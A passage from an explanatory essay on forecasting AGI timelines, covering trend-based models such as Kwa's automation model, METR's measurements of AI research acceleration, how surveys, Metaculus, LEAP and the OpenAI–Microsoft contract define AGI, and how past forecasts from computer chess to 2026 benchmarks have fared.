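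One reader objected in a comment on the August post that speeding up human coders isn't evidence that AI can do without them. If AI did 95% of the work instantly and people had to do the rest, the uplift would be 20, but a company that dismissed its engineers would never finish a program. The group's full model partly addresses this by requiring AI to handle the whole range of coding tasks. However, the date when AI will manage the last few tasks depends on how their difficulty is distributed, which nobody has measured.

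### Kwa's eight-parameter model

Kwa published a simpler alternative in February 2026, in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. It has eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model, and doesn't use time horizons at all. It forecasts f, the share of AI research and development tasks that AI can do:

f = σ(v × (ln(C × S) − ln E)).

As before, σ is the logistic function. C is compute and S is software efficiency, so C × S is effective compute. E is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and v describes how quickly the share rises from there. Kwa assumes that raising the share from 50% to 73% takes between 4.5 and 67 times as much effective compute.

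In the median simulation, AI can do more than 99% of the tasks in 2032. Kwa chose mostly cautious assumptions. For instance, the share never reaches 100%, and people remain the bottleneck on whatever AI can't do. He says the parameters are educated guesses and the work took about 15 hours. He couldn't test the model on earlier years because AI did so little of the research before 2025.

Kwa's equation is closely related to the uplift calculation. If people work only on the tasks that AI can't do, and AI does the others almost instantly, uplift is 1/(1 − f). Uplift minus 1 is then f/(1 − f), and substituting Kwa's equation gives

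u − 1 = (C × S / E)^v.

So whenever effective compute grows exponentially, uplift minus 1 does too, as the AI Futures Project assumes. The two forecasts differ mainly in their numbers. Kwa starts with compute growing 2.6-fold a year and software efficiency growing fivefold, so effective compute grows 13-fold. At that pace, his range for v makes uplift minus 1 double every 5 to 14 months, which puts Kokotajlo's five months at the fast end. Kwa's 99% also corresponds to an uplift of 100, while an uplift of 20 corresponds to 95%.

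Kwa names two key uncertainties, how to measure progress in algorithms and how effective compute relates to the share of real tasks that AI can do. The second is the threshold problem again. Under his assumptions, raising that share from 50% to 99% takes between 1,000 and 240 million times as much effective compute. If effective compute grows at a constant 13-fold a year, that would take 2.7 to 7.5 years. Kwa finds that dates after 2036 require both slow automation and steeply diminishing returns to research, unless progress stalls or somebody deliberately slows it. His range is narrow compared with the two decades that one setting can add to the AI Futures Model's forecast, but it is only as reliable as the guesses behind it.

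### Whether three methods are better than one

The time horizon, uplift and revenue gave similar dates for the Automated Coder in August 2026. The group found this somewhat encouraging, and Kokotajlo became slightly more confident in his forecast. He pointed out that he had guessed the parameters without first working out which dates they would produce.

Independent estimates that agree deserve more trust than one estimate. If three forecasts each have a standard deviation of 24 months and their errors are unrelated, their average has a standard deviation of 14 months. But if the errors have a correlation of 0.7, the average has a standard deviation of 21 months, only slightly below that of a single forecast.

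The same few people chose the parameters for all three methods, and they admit they may have unconsciously favoured values that confirmed their views. Lifland had seen results from the simple uplift model before he set his own uplift parameters. All three methods also feed into the same simulation, with the same assumptions about chips, staff and how much AI speeds up research. An error in any of these assumptions would shift all three dates together.

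Such an error seems to have come to light within three months. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's work. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported that scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% range 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Their August model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%, even with Kokotajlo's parameters, the most aggressive in the group.

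### The November forecasts

Lifland and colleagues then focused on a later milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher. A company reaches it when it would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Lifland and colleagues now expect this in 2027, while Lifland's median had been around 2030.

They used several methods, and these are the main results.

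| Method | Date for the Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Straight-line growth in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in research uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Anthropic's figures on how much research it has automated | Late 2027 |
| Exponential growth in the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |

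These dates aren't independent either, because all the methods use evidence from Anthropic. The earliest date comes from the small minority of the model's simulations in which AI was already speeding up research far more than Lifland and colleagues had expected. When they kept only the simulations that also matched an estimated 1.2-fold speed-up in May, the date moved later. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

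The present value of uplift is still hard to establish. In informal polls, Anthropic staff using the company's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. In the uplift formula, that figure would put the Automated Coder four months away, but the staff were describing all their work, not just coding. Research progress may also speed up much less than productivity, because research needs computing power for experiments. With middling values for Kwa's parameters, 12 times as much labour produces only about 1.7 times as much research.

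Outsiders can't check most of the evidence. Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR cautions that much of the redacted material has several plausible interpretations. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the research but said it was "hard to say exactly how much", according to Mother Jones.

Anthropic's safety policy shows that a clear threshold helps but doesn't remove uncertainty about whether it has been met. One of the policy's thresholds is met when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. The threshold is on the same scale as the measurement, so nobody has to guess where it lies. Anthropic said in early November that it might meet this threshold imminently. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right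 now*, concluded from METR's report that Anthropic already had. The estimate is 1.9, but its range of 1.5 to 2.8 falls on both sides of 2, so the measurement alone can't establish whether the threshold has been met.

### From automated coding to general intelligence

An Automated Coder could write any program its company needed and still be poor at choosing which experiments to run. The AI Futures Project calls skill at choosing experiments "research taste" and models it separately. Automated coding speeds up experiments until the company runs short of computing power for them, after which better research taste matters more. In the model, AI becomes a Superhuman AI Researcher only when it has both skills.

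A later stage in the model comes closest to AGI. The group calls it Top-Expert-Dominating AI, meaning an AI at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The model's test is whether the AI could automate 95% of the remote jobs in the United States. In December 2025 the group described its conversion from research skill to general ability as very rough. In November 2026 its members gave a 35% to 65% chance of such an AI before 2028.

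Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that METR's findings are evidence only about the automation of AI research. People who expect AGI to take much longer often accept that AI will automate this research. But they doubt that the resulting AI will quickly become good at everything else, because developers would still have to collect data from other fields. METR's measurements at Anthropic provide no evidence about this. Tadepalli also thinks more computing power for experiments probably explains part of the acceleration.

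Understanding AI's *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities* gives a reason other fields may be slower to automate. Robots can learn to walk in a simulation because a floor is easy to simulate. Hammering a nail is much harder to learn that way, because small errors in the simulated forces can lead the robot to learn the wrong technique. Programming and mathematics resemble walking, because a computer can easily set problems and check the answers. Much office work depends on how clients and colleagues react, which nobody can simulate well.

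In December 2025, Kokotajlo named two such limits that he took seriously, AI's difficulty with learning on the job and with learning from less data. He thought, however, that AI might automate most AI research without overcoming either, and that the faster research would then find ways around them. That is possible, but an AI with a better learning method may still have to wait for the experience it learns from. For example, an AI running a sales team would have to wait a year to see which customers stay that long, however fast it writes code.

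## How surveys, forecasting platforms and contracts fix the wording

People who still want a date for AGI itself can write an operational definition in advance, specifying which observation would settle whether a system counts as AGI. Researchers use such definitions in surveys, forecasting websites use them to score predictions, and a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft depended on one for almost seven years.

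### Two dates from one survey

In October 2023 Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. Their paper, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, gives two forecasts of when machines will outperform people at everything.

One survey question is about "high-level machine intelligence", which arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The other is about "full automation of labor", which arrives "when all occupations are fully automatable", meaning that unaided machines could do each one better and more cheaply than people. For both questions, respondents were told to ignore cases where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

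The 1,714 respondents who answered about tasks gave a 50% chance by 2047, while the 774 who answered about occupations gave the same chance by 2116.

An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should also be able to do every occupation. The forecast date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, but it was 69 years later. Earlier surveys also had a gap, of 75 years in 2016 and 104 years in 2022.

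Grace and colleagues don't know the cause, but they suggest several possibilities. Respondents may not think of an occupation as a collection of tasks. Only the tasks question included the assumption that science continues without major disruption, so respondents in the occupations group may have allowed for wars and other setbacks. That group had also just estimated when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers could be automated, and then the work of an occupation they expected to be among the last. Picturing the hardest job to automate may well have led them to give a later date for all occupations.

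Sarma and colleagues say the occupations forecast requires economic deployment as well as capability. The instruction about feasibility rules out that reading, although some respondents may have had deployment in mind anyway.

The format of the answer also affected the forecasts. Half the respondents gave the probability of a milestone by certain years, and the other half gave the years by which it would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. For the tasks question, even odds were 34 years away in the first format and 17 years away in the second. That 17-year gap is larger than the 13-year shift in the combined date between the summer of 2022 and the autumn of 2023, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT.

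Grace and colleagues also made a simple trend forecast. They asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own field had covered since they joined it, then extended that pace. The median result was 19 years, much closer to the 24 years for tasks than to the 93 years for occupations. Each researcher had to judge where human level was, so the threshold was also a matter of opinion.

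### The LEAP panel's definition

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments). The eighth wave ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) doesn't give the total number of respondents, but 264 experts and superforecasters had completed both this wave and the first.

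The panel's definition of AGI is much more detailed than the ones in the 2023 survey. The system must be commercially available and cost at most five times as much as the equivalent human labour. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must do at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks better than a 90th-percentile professional did in 2025.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that most LEAP panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming they do, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

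The date of 2050 leaves out the 20% chance that the panel does not agree this century. Someone who held all of the experts' median views would put the overall chance of agreement at 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. It would reach 50% in about 2057.

Letting the panel decide provides a way to settle the question, but respondents then have to predict when the panel will decide that AGI has arrived. Someone who expects AGI in 2040, followed by five years of argument, should answer 2045.

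An earlier LEAP question asked what percentage of the 2030 panel would choose a "rapid" scenario for AI progress, but the institute's report presented the answers as the probability of rapid progress. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* pointed out that these are different numbers. Suppose someone gives rapid progress a 30% chance and expects the whole panel to recognise it if it happens. That person should expect the percentage to be either 0 or 100, with 0 more likely. The institute corrected its wording.

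The AGI question has a smaller inconsistency. A footnote in the institute's post describes AGI as exceeding "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. That is a stricter standard than exceeding the 90th percentile, and the footnote also omits the cost limit.

Experts who share a definition still disagree a lot about the answer. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that, across all the questions they asked, about half the variation in expert forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty and the other half from differences between experts.

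### Metaculus's two questions

Metaculus, a website that collects and scores forecasts, has two long-running questions about AGI. A user called Anthony (2020) posted the easier one, now titled *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*. An early version was titled *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*. The harder question, *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), followed that August.

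Each question requires one system to pass four tests. A Manifold market that copies the harder question gives the details of its Turing test, and Longterm Wiki summarises the rest.

| | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | A Turing test of the type used for the Loebner Silver Prize | A two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges ask difficult questions |
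| Knowledge and reasoning | 90% on the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of common sense in reading | A high score on MMLU |
| Technical skill | 75th percentile in mathematics on the SAT, a US university entrance exam | A high score on APPS, a coding benchmark |
| Action | Exploring all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Robotic skills |
| Median forecast, June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | February 2033 |
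| Middle half of the forecast | November 2026 to March 2032 | March 2029 to June 2041 |
| Number of forecasters | About 1,700 | About 1,900 |

Both questions were still open in June 2026. The forecast for the harder one moved from April 2030 to June 2033 during 2025, then moved slightly earlier. Between October 2025 and June 2026, the forecast for weakly general AI moved from October 2027 to June 2028, so the milestone was still forecast to be two years away, even though AI had improved quickly in that time. One possible reason is that forecasters were predicting when somebody would satisfy the question's exact wording.

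AI systems may already have passed three of the four easier tests. In February 2026 Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, credited GPT-4.5 with passing the Turing test, GPT-3 the Winograd test and GPT-4 the SAT, which left only the Atari game, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). In 2023 *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* had argued that the Turing test would be the hardest of the four, because it is the only one in which a human opponent tries to make the system fail.

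Mollick's examples don't satisfy the question, because it requires a single "unified" system that could, for instance, explain its reasoning on an exam question. A newer model could probably pass all three tests, but the question also requires the training data to include fewer than ten SAT papers, and a model trained on much of the web has almost certainly seen more. Read strictly, this condition could exclude a system that was better than people at every job.

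The Turing test criterion is open to interpretation as well. Metaculus resolved another question, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021), as "ambiguous" in March 2025. The AGI question requires only a test of the same type, so somebody has to decide which tests qualify. If people dispute the result, the question's author and two AI experts he has chosen settle it by majority vote.

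Traders on Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, have argued over both kinds of problem. In *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025*, one trader bet "no" because of the Atari game and the requirement for a unified system. Another refused to bet because the result depended on agreement among "industry experts", whom the trader considered biased.

The opposite worry is that a system could pass every test without being generally intelligent. Longterm Wiki's summary cautions that such a system may still lack the independence to replace workers. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak* gave a 76% chance that the first system to meet the harder criteria would not really be AGI. The market was tiny, and its creator will resolve it by whether they feel comfortable calling the system AGI, which is a vaguer test than the criteria being judged.

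### A forecast without a definition

The *State of AI Report*, by contrast, predicts AGI without defining it. Nathan Benaich of the investment firm Air Street Capital publishes the report each autumn with predictions for the next 12 months, and grades the previous year's. The last of the nine predictions in the October 2026 edition is "AGI 2027", and the reason given is how fast AI is advancing.

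The blogger Jason Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 prediction be scored?"), argues that nobody will be able to grade this one. A common way to grade a forecast is the Brier score,

(p − o)²,

where p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. "AGI 2027" comes with no probability and no way to determine o. Anyone who agrees with Greg Brockman that the AGI era had begun by September 2026 could mark it correct before 2027 starts. Someone who applies LEAP's definition could mark it wrong at the end of 2027 on exactly the same evidence.

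Benaich's other predictions show why it helps to define an outcome precisely. Of the ten from 2025, he graded two as correct, five as partly correct and three as wrong, and he required a prediction with several conditions to meet all of them. One of the failures was about AI agents that shop for people. Agents did begin to buy things, but they fell short of the predicted 5% of large retailers' online sales, and spending on advertising for agents fell short of the predicted $5 billion. Because the prediction included numbers, readers could tell from its failure that the change was real but still small.

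The report does have evidence of fast progress. Lee cites its figures for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, which grew from about $30 billion at the start of 2026 to about $105 billion by late summer. But estimating a date for artificial general intelligence also requires knowing how much more progress is needed.

Lee offers two defences of the prediction. The first is that it may be more of a declaration for the report's tenth anniversary than a measurement. The second is that leaving out the definition could be the honest choice, because stricter definitions give later dates. The second defence has some merit, since no single definition has general support. But if a forecaster leaves the definition out, each reader will supply a different one, and the forecaster will get credit or blame for predictions they may not have intended.

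### When money depended on the definition

OpenAI and Microsoft had a much stronger reason to agree on what AGI means, because under their 2019 partnership Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. Willison (2026) traces later versions of this condition in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*.

The original contract became public in 2026 as evidence in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. It defined AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", according to TechYes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026). This nearly matches the definition in OpenAI's charter and leaves the same doubt about which work counts. OpenAI could gain from an early declaration of AGI, and Microsoft from a late one.

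Their 2023 agreement replaced this with a financial test, The Information reported in December 2024. OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion. Microsoft's planning documents from early 2023 set a target return of $92 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026). The two figures are similar, which suggests that the threshold had more to do with repaying investors than with intelligence.

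A profit test is easier to apply than a phrase about valuable work, but it measures commercial success rather than capability. A company could earn $100 billion by selling advertising in a chatbot that no researcher would call AGI, while a system that could do every job might earn nothing if its developer gave it away. Even this test wasn't entirely objective, because it depended on the ability to generate profits, which a company's accounts don't show.

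In October 2025 the companies turned to judges. If OpenAI declared AGI, an independent expert panel would have to verify it, according to Microsoft (2025). Several rights and payments depended on the result:

- OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.
- Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, would be the only one to offer OpenAI's models to other developers until AGI.
- Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first.

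Microsoft's rights to models and products no longer depended on AGI. They ran through 2032 and included models developed after AGI. The agreement also set compute thresholds that would apply if Microsoft itself used OpenAI's technology to develop AGI. Microsoft described these thresholds only as much larger than the systems then used to train leading models.

In February 2026 Microsoft and OpenAI said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for applying it had not changed. Two months later they stopped tying OpenAI's revenue-share payments to AGI. Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI would keep making the payments through 2030, "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress" and up to a fixed total. OpenAI's *Next phase of Microsoft partnership* gives the same terms. Microsoft kept its licence through 2032, though it was no longer exclusive. Willison concludes that the AGI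 clause is no longer in effect.

Microsoft and OpenAI knew far more about OpenAI's systems than outside forecasters do, and they could afford any expert they wanted. They still chose calendar dates over a date that depended on AGI. This doesn't prove that the definition was unworkable, since they renegotiated much else at the same time, including OpenAI's freedom to sell through other cloud companies, and Microsoft may have wanted predictable payments.

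### Precision and relevance

The forecasts in this section run from 2027 to 2116.

| What has to happen | Date | How people would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| "AGI", undefined | 2027 | No method given |
| Metaculus's four easier tests | June 2028 | Tests, with a vote if people disagree |
| Metaculus's four harder tests | February 2033 | Tests |
| Machines can do every task | 2047 | No method given |
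| LEAP's definition | 2050, if before 2100 | Agreement by most of the panel |
| Machines can do every occupation | 2116 | No method given |

The dates differ partly because of wording and partly because different groups answered at different times. The researchers surveyed in 2023, for example, hadn't seen the models of 2026. The two dates from that survey give the fairest comparison of wordings, since they come from the same population in the same month.

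Precise criteria make it possible to show that a forecast was wrong, which is the main reason to use them, but they go out of date. In 2020 a high score on the Winograd test seemed to be good evidence of general intelligence, but GPT-3 achieved one, and few people would now call it an AGI on that basis. Forecasters also have to study details of the wording that have little to do with AI. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* complains that people on prediction markets and Metaculus constantly game the resolution criteria.

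A precise definition can also leave out part of what people want to know. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 experts on when digital minds might exist. They limited the term to computer systems with subjective experience, partly so that everyone had the same thing in mind. This made the answers easier to compare, but it excluded systems without experience that might still matter morally.

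Vague wording such as "AI that changes the world" is close to what most people care about, and it can't become obsolete the way a benchmark can. But two observers could look at the same world in 2035 and disagree about whether the forecast had come true.

LEAP compromises by combining a detailed definition with a panel that applies it. Panelists could overlook an irrelevant technicality, such as too many exam papers in the training data. They could also stretch the definition towards their own idea of AGI, particularly since nobody is likely to test a system on 90% of the tasks in every office occupation.

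### A separate forecast for each definition

A forecaster can list several definitions and estimate, for each, the probability that AI will ever meet it and a range of dates if it does. LEAP's question has this form for a single definition, with an 80% chance that AI meets it before 2100 and then the dates if it does.

To combine the results, the forecaster also needs a weight for each definition, such as the probability that it is what the person asking has in mind. With wᵢ for the weight of definition i and Fᵢ(t) for the chance that AI meets it by date t, the combined chance is

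F(t) = Σ wᵢ Fᵢ(t).

The table uses invented numbers and assumes that AI will eventually meet all three definitions, with dates that follow a bell curve.

| Definition | Weight | Average date | Standard deviation | Chance by 2032 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does most office tasks | 50% | 2029 | 2 years | 93% |
| Does every office occupation | 30% | 2036 | 5 years | 21% |
| Does all work, including physical work | 20% | 2050 | 10 years | 4% |
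| **Combined** | | **2035** | **9.6 years** | **54%** |

The combined figure of 54% isn't the forecaster's view under any of the definitions. A government worried about office jobs would want the 93% figure, and one planning for robots in construction would want the 4% figure.

The variance of the combined date has two parts:

Var(T) = Σ wᵢ σᵢ² + Σ wᵢ (μᵢ − μ)².

Here μᵢ and σᵢ are the average date and standard deviation under definition i, and μ is the combined average. The first sum measures uncertainty about AI, and the second comes from mixing definitions. In the example, the second accounts for 68% of the total. The person asking could remove it by saying which definition they meant, but research on AI could not reduce it.

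Listing definitions side by side can also help forecasters catch contradictions. If meeting one definition guarantees meeting another, the second must be at least as likely as the first by any date. The 2023 survey breaks this rule because its date for every occupation is later than its date for every task, even though machines that can do every task can do every occupation. Respondents who gave both answers on the same page would probably have noticed the contradiction.

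The equivalent for a trend line is to publish a date for every threshold. Burtsev defines the crossing date as a function T(y), the first time capability reaches level y. Readers can then pick the level they care about and see how much the date depends on it, but they still have to know which level corresponds to their definition of AGI.

Separate forecasts take more work, and a journalist who wants a headline may still quote only the earliest date. They also don't resolve disagreements that aren't about definitions. Sarma and colleagues observe that people who share a definition, an employer and the same data often disagree widely about when AGI will arrive.

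For some decisions, Sarma and colleagues suggest using observable triggers instead of a date for AGI. One is AI completing several-week software projects by itself, and another is AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. Either would be a reason to revise plans that assume slow progress. According to Anthropic's figures, which Lee takes from Benaich's report, Claude led under 1% of the company's model research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. Before using those figures for the second trigger, a government would have to decide whether work that Claude leads counts as "substantially automated".

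## How trend-based forecasts have turned out

By late 2026, the dates given in many trend-based forecasts had passed. A trend line can mispredict the quantity it plots, or predict it correctly and still mislead people if the event they expected at the threshold doesn't happen. Computer chess has the longest record of both kinds of failure.

### Computer chess

Chess players have ratings on the Elo scale. If one player's rating is Δ points above another's, the stronger player's expected score per game is

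1 / (1 + 10^(−Δ/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. A lead of 100 points is worth 64%, and a lead of 400 is worth 91%. A beginner has a rating of about 800 and a professional about 2200. The world champion has a rating too, so the threshold was a known value on the same axis as the trend.

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) gives a 1957 program a rating of about 800, though the source for that figure is weak. By 1982 the best programs had reached master level, about 2200, a gain of 56 points a year. Extending that line to 2851, a rating Garry Kasparov later held, gives about 1994. A common estimate of the average gain over the four decades before the late 1990s is 40 points a year, which gives 1998.

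IBM's Deep Blue beat world champion Garry Kasparov by 3½ to 2½ in May 1997. Both lines came within about three years of that date, which is impressive for a forecast made 15 years ahead, although choosing the lower growth rate relies on some hindsight.

Experts at a computer chess championship in 1982 gave a wide range of forecasts for when a program would become world champion. One predicted it would happen within five years, another said ten, and others said never. Ken Thompson, who had helped build one of the best chess machines, expected it to take more than 20. The programmers Dan and Kathe Spracklen said 15 years, which was exactly right, and the most common guess was around 2000. A team at Carnegie Mellon had predicted in 1957 that it would happen by 1967.

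Deep Blue's 1997 win over Kasparov didn't prove that it was the stronger player, so the date when computers overtook the best human players is unclear. A player rated 100 points below an opponent would win about one six-game match in eight if no games were drawn, and Deep Blue had lost the previous year's match by 4 to 2. AI Impacts dates the overtaking to 2006, when the program Rybka was rated 2902 on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list and Kasparov was rated 2851. Much of the nine-year gap probably comes from hardware, because the association tests programs on ordinary computers and Deep Blue used special chips. The programs are also rated on games against each other, so their ratings aren't strictly comparable with people's.

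A forecaster who had plotted computing speed instead would have struggled. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second. In 2009 a program on a mobile phone performed similarly in a tournament while examining fewer than 20,000. Better software had cut the speed needed for that level of play by a factor of 10,000 in 12 years.

Chess program ratings kept following the trend line after 1997. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found that the best program's rating rose fairly steadily from 1984 to 2018. The largest jump, in 2008, equaled only four years of ordinary progress, and part of it came from new test computers. By July 2020 the top rating was 3558.

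But many people had expected more than good chess. Claude Shannon, who wrote about chess programs in 1949, hoped the problem would "act as a wedge in attacking other problems". According to Persuasion's *Our Deep Blue Moment*, commentators in 1997 were used to thinking of elite chess as the pinnacle of human intellect. Chess programs went on to beat every human player but still couldn't do other intellectual work, such as writing a letter. A forecaster who had taken the champion's rating as the threshold for general intelligence would have predicted the date of the match almost correctly, but would have wrongly expected general intelligence to arrive then.

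### The case for extending the line

Forecasts of the plotted quantity have done well in other fields too. The Indian Express article *How do you measure an AI boom?* compares METR's time-horizon chart with Moore's law, Gordon Moore's prediction that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling at a steady pace. The prediction held for more than 50 years, though Moore lengthened the doubling time from one year to two in 1975.

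Someone can extend a trend line without knowing which invention will keep it going. A forecaster who expected progress in computer chips only when they could name the next advance would have bet against it at almost any time in those 50 years, and usually lost. Computer chess ratings also kept rising as the sources of improvement changed. The Spracklens attributed about 90% of the improvement up to 1982 to faster computers, while much of the later improvement came from software.

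In April 2025, METR reported that the time horizons of AI models were doubling every seven months. Soon afterward, the AI Futures Project predicted a faster curve, and the time horizons of OpenAI's newest models matched it within days, as Astral Codex Ten's *AI Futures* recounts. One result is little evidence, even though the project made its prediction beforehand.

### Todd's scorecard

Benjamin Todd, a founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, published a broader test in October 2026. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* compared 18 months of progress with forecasts by superforecasters, AI researchers, company leaders and Todd himself. He made his formal forecasts on the LEAP panel, which he joined in August 2025.

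| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard maths problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
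| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open maths problem | Median AI researcher, December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, while AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and he suggests it would have been wise to expect anything they promised in six months to take six to 18 months. Three of his own five formal forecasts were within his stated range, and the other two predicted much slower progress than occurred.

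Scoring forecasts before their deadlines favours this result. In October, a scorer can already show that a forecast for the end of 2026 was too low, but can't show that it was too high until the deadline passes. Todd's forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies may still prove too high. Early scoring doesn't explain a maths forecast that was wrong by 28 years, however. Todd also chose which forecasts to include, and several depend on the same rapid progress in maths and programming, so the table contains fewer independent tests than forecasts.

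Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports smaller errors than Todd's table, where the large errors are mostly in forecasts for 2026. The median forecast for the best FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual best was 40.7%. Forecasters were also about right on a test of machine-learning research. Their forecasts were 20 points too low on Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, and about 13 points too low on OSWorld, which tests simple computer use.

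Todd gives two reasons for his mistakes. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often placed his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also hadn't realized that, if progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark is about as large as one from 10% to 20%.

Forecasts of the best FrontierMath score depend heavily on the starting point and the scale. The best score was 2% in late 2024, until OpenAI's o3 raised it to 24% that December. A year later it was about 41%. On a log-odds scale, a straight line from 2% to 41% reaches 91% by September 2026, close to the actual 94%, but a line from 24% reaches only 55%. On the raw-score scale, the line from 2% reaches 70%. A forecaster at the end of 2025 had no obvious way to know which of the three lines would be accurate.

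Mathematics also differs from chess in that high scores came with major new results. Todd had expected a wider gap between solving hard problems with known answers and finding new results, and he gave AI only a 7% chance of solving a problem such as a Millennium Prize problem by December 2027. OpenAI published an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in the same month that FrontierMath scores reached 94%, and an Anthropic mathematician used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November. The benchmark was a good sign of the results people cared about, although nobody had established beforehand which score would correspond to them.

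AI capabilities advanced faster than forecast, but forecasts of the economic effects were more accurate. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large change in GDP or employment by this point.

### METR's line was too slow

METR's original trend line has underestimated AI time horizons by a wide margin. Starting from o3's horizon of 110 minutes in April 2025, the line's doubling time of 207 days gives a horizon of about 13 hours by 20 November 2026. METR reported up to 27 hours on that date, a level this projection would not have reached until mid-2027. Because o3 was above the fitted line, a projection from the line itself would have been even lower. METR used different tasks for the two measurements, so the size of the error is approximate, but the later measurements consistently show a shorter doubling time.

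Many of the warnings in 2025 were about the opposite error. Second Thoughts had cited the seven-month doubling time as evidence against the most aggressive forecasts, but this argument weakened as the doubling time fell. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus rejected a popular claim, based on the chart, that within 12 months AI would do a reasonable job on most of the messiest cognitive tasks that take longer than an hour.

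He seems to have been right about that. In March 2026, nearly a year later, OpenAI's agents completed only 23% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The horizon had grown faster than the trend, but the agents still lacked the real-world ability that people had inferred from it.

By May 2026, Marcus had a narrower objection. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, he granted that Anthropic's Mythos was very good at coding, but said that 50% success is a low bar and that nobody had shown the same curves at 95% or 99%. He also doubted that coding results were evidence of broad superintelligence. The faster trend doesn't resolve these objections, but it is evidence against the early slowdown some people expected. It also brings forward the date for every fixed horizon, so assuming that progress would probably fall short of the trend was a poor correction to the chart.

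### Cotra's two forecasts

Ajeya Cotra's forecasts for 2026 show how hard it is to correct a trend by judgement. On 14 January she predicted the longest 50% time horizon any model would have by the end of the year. The best measured model, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. Horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year since 2019, and at that rate the longest would be somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. She raised her median to 24 hours because the recent pace might be faster, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th of about 40.

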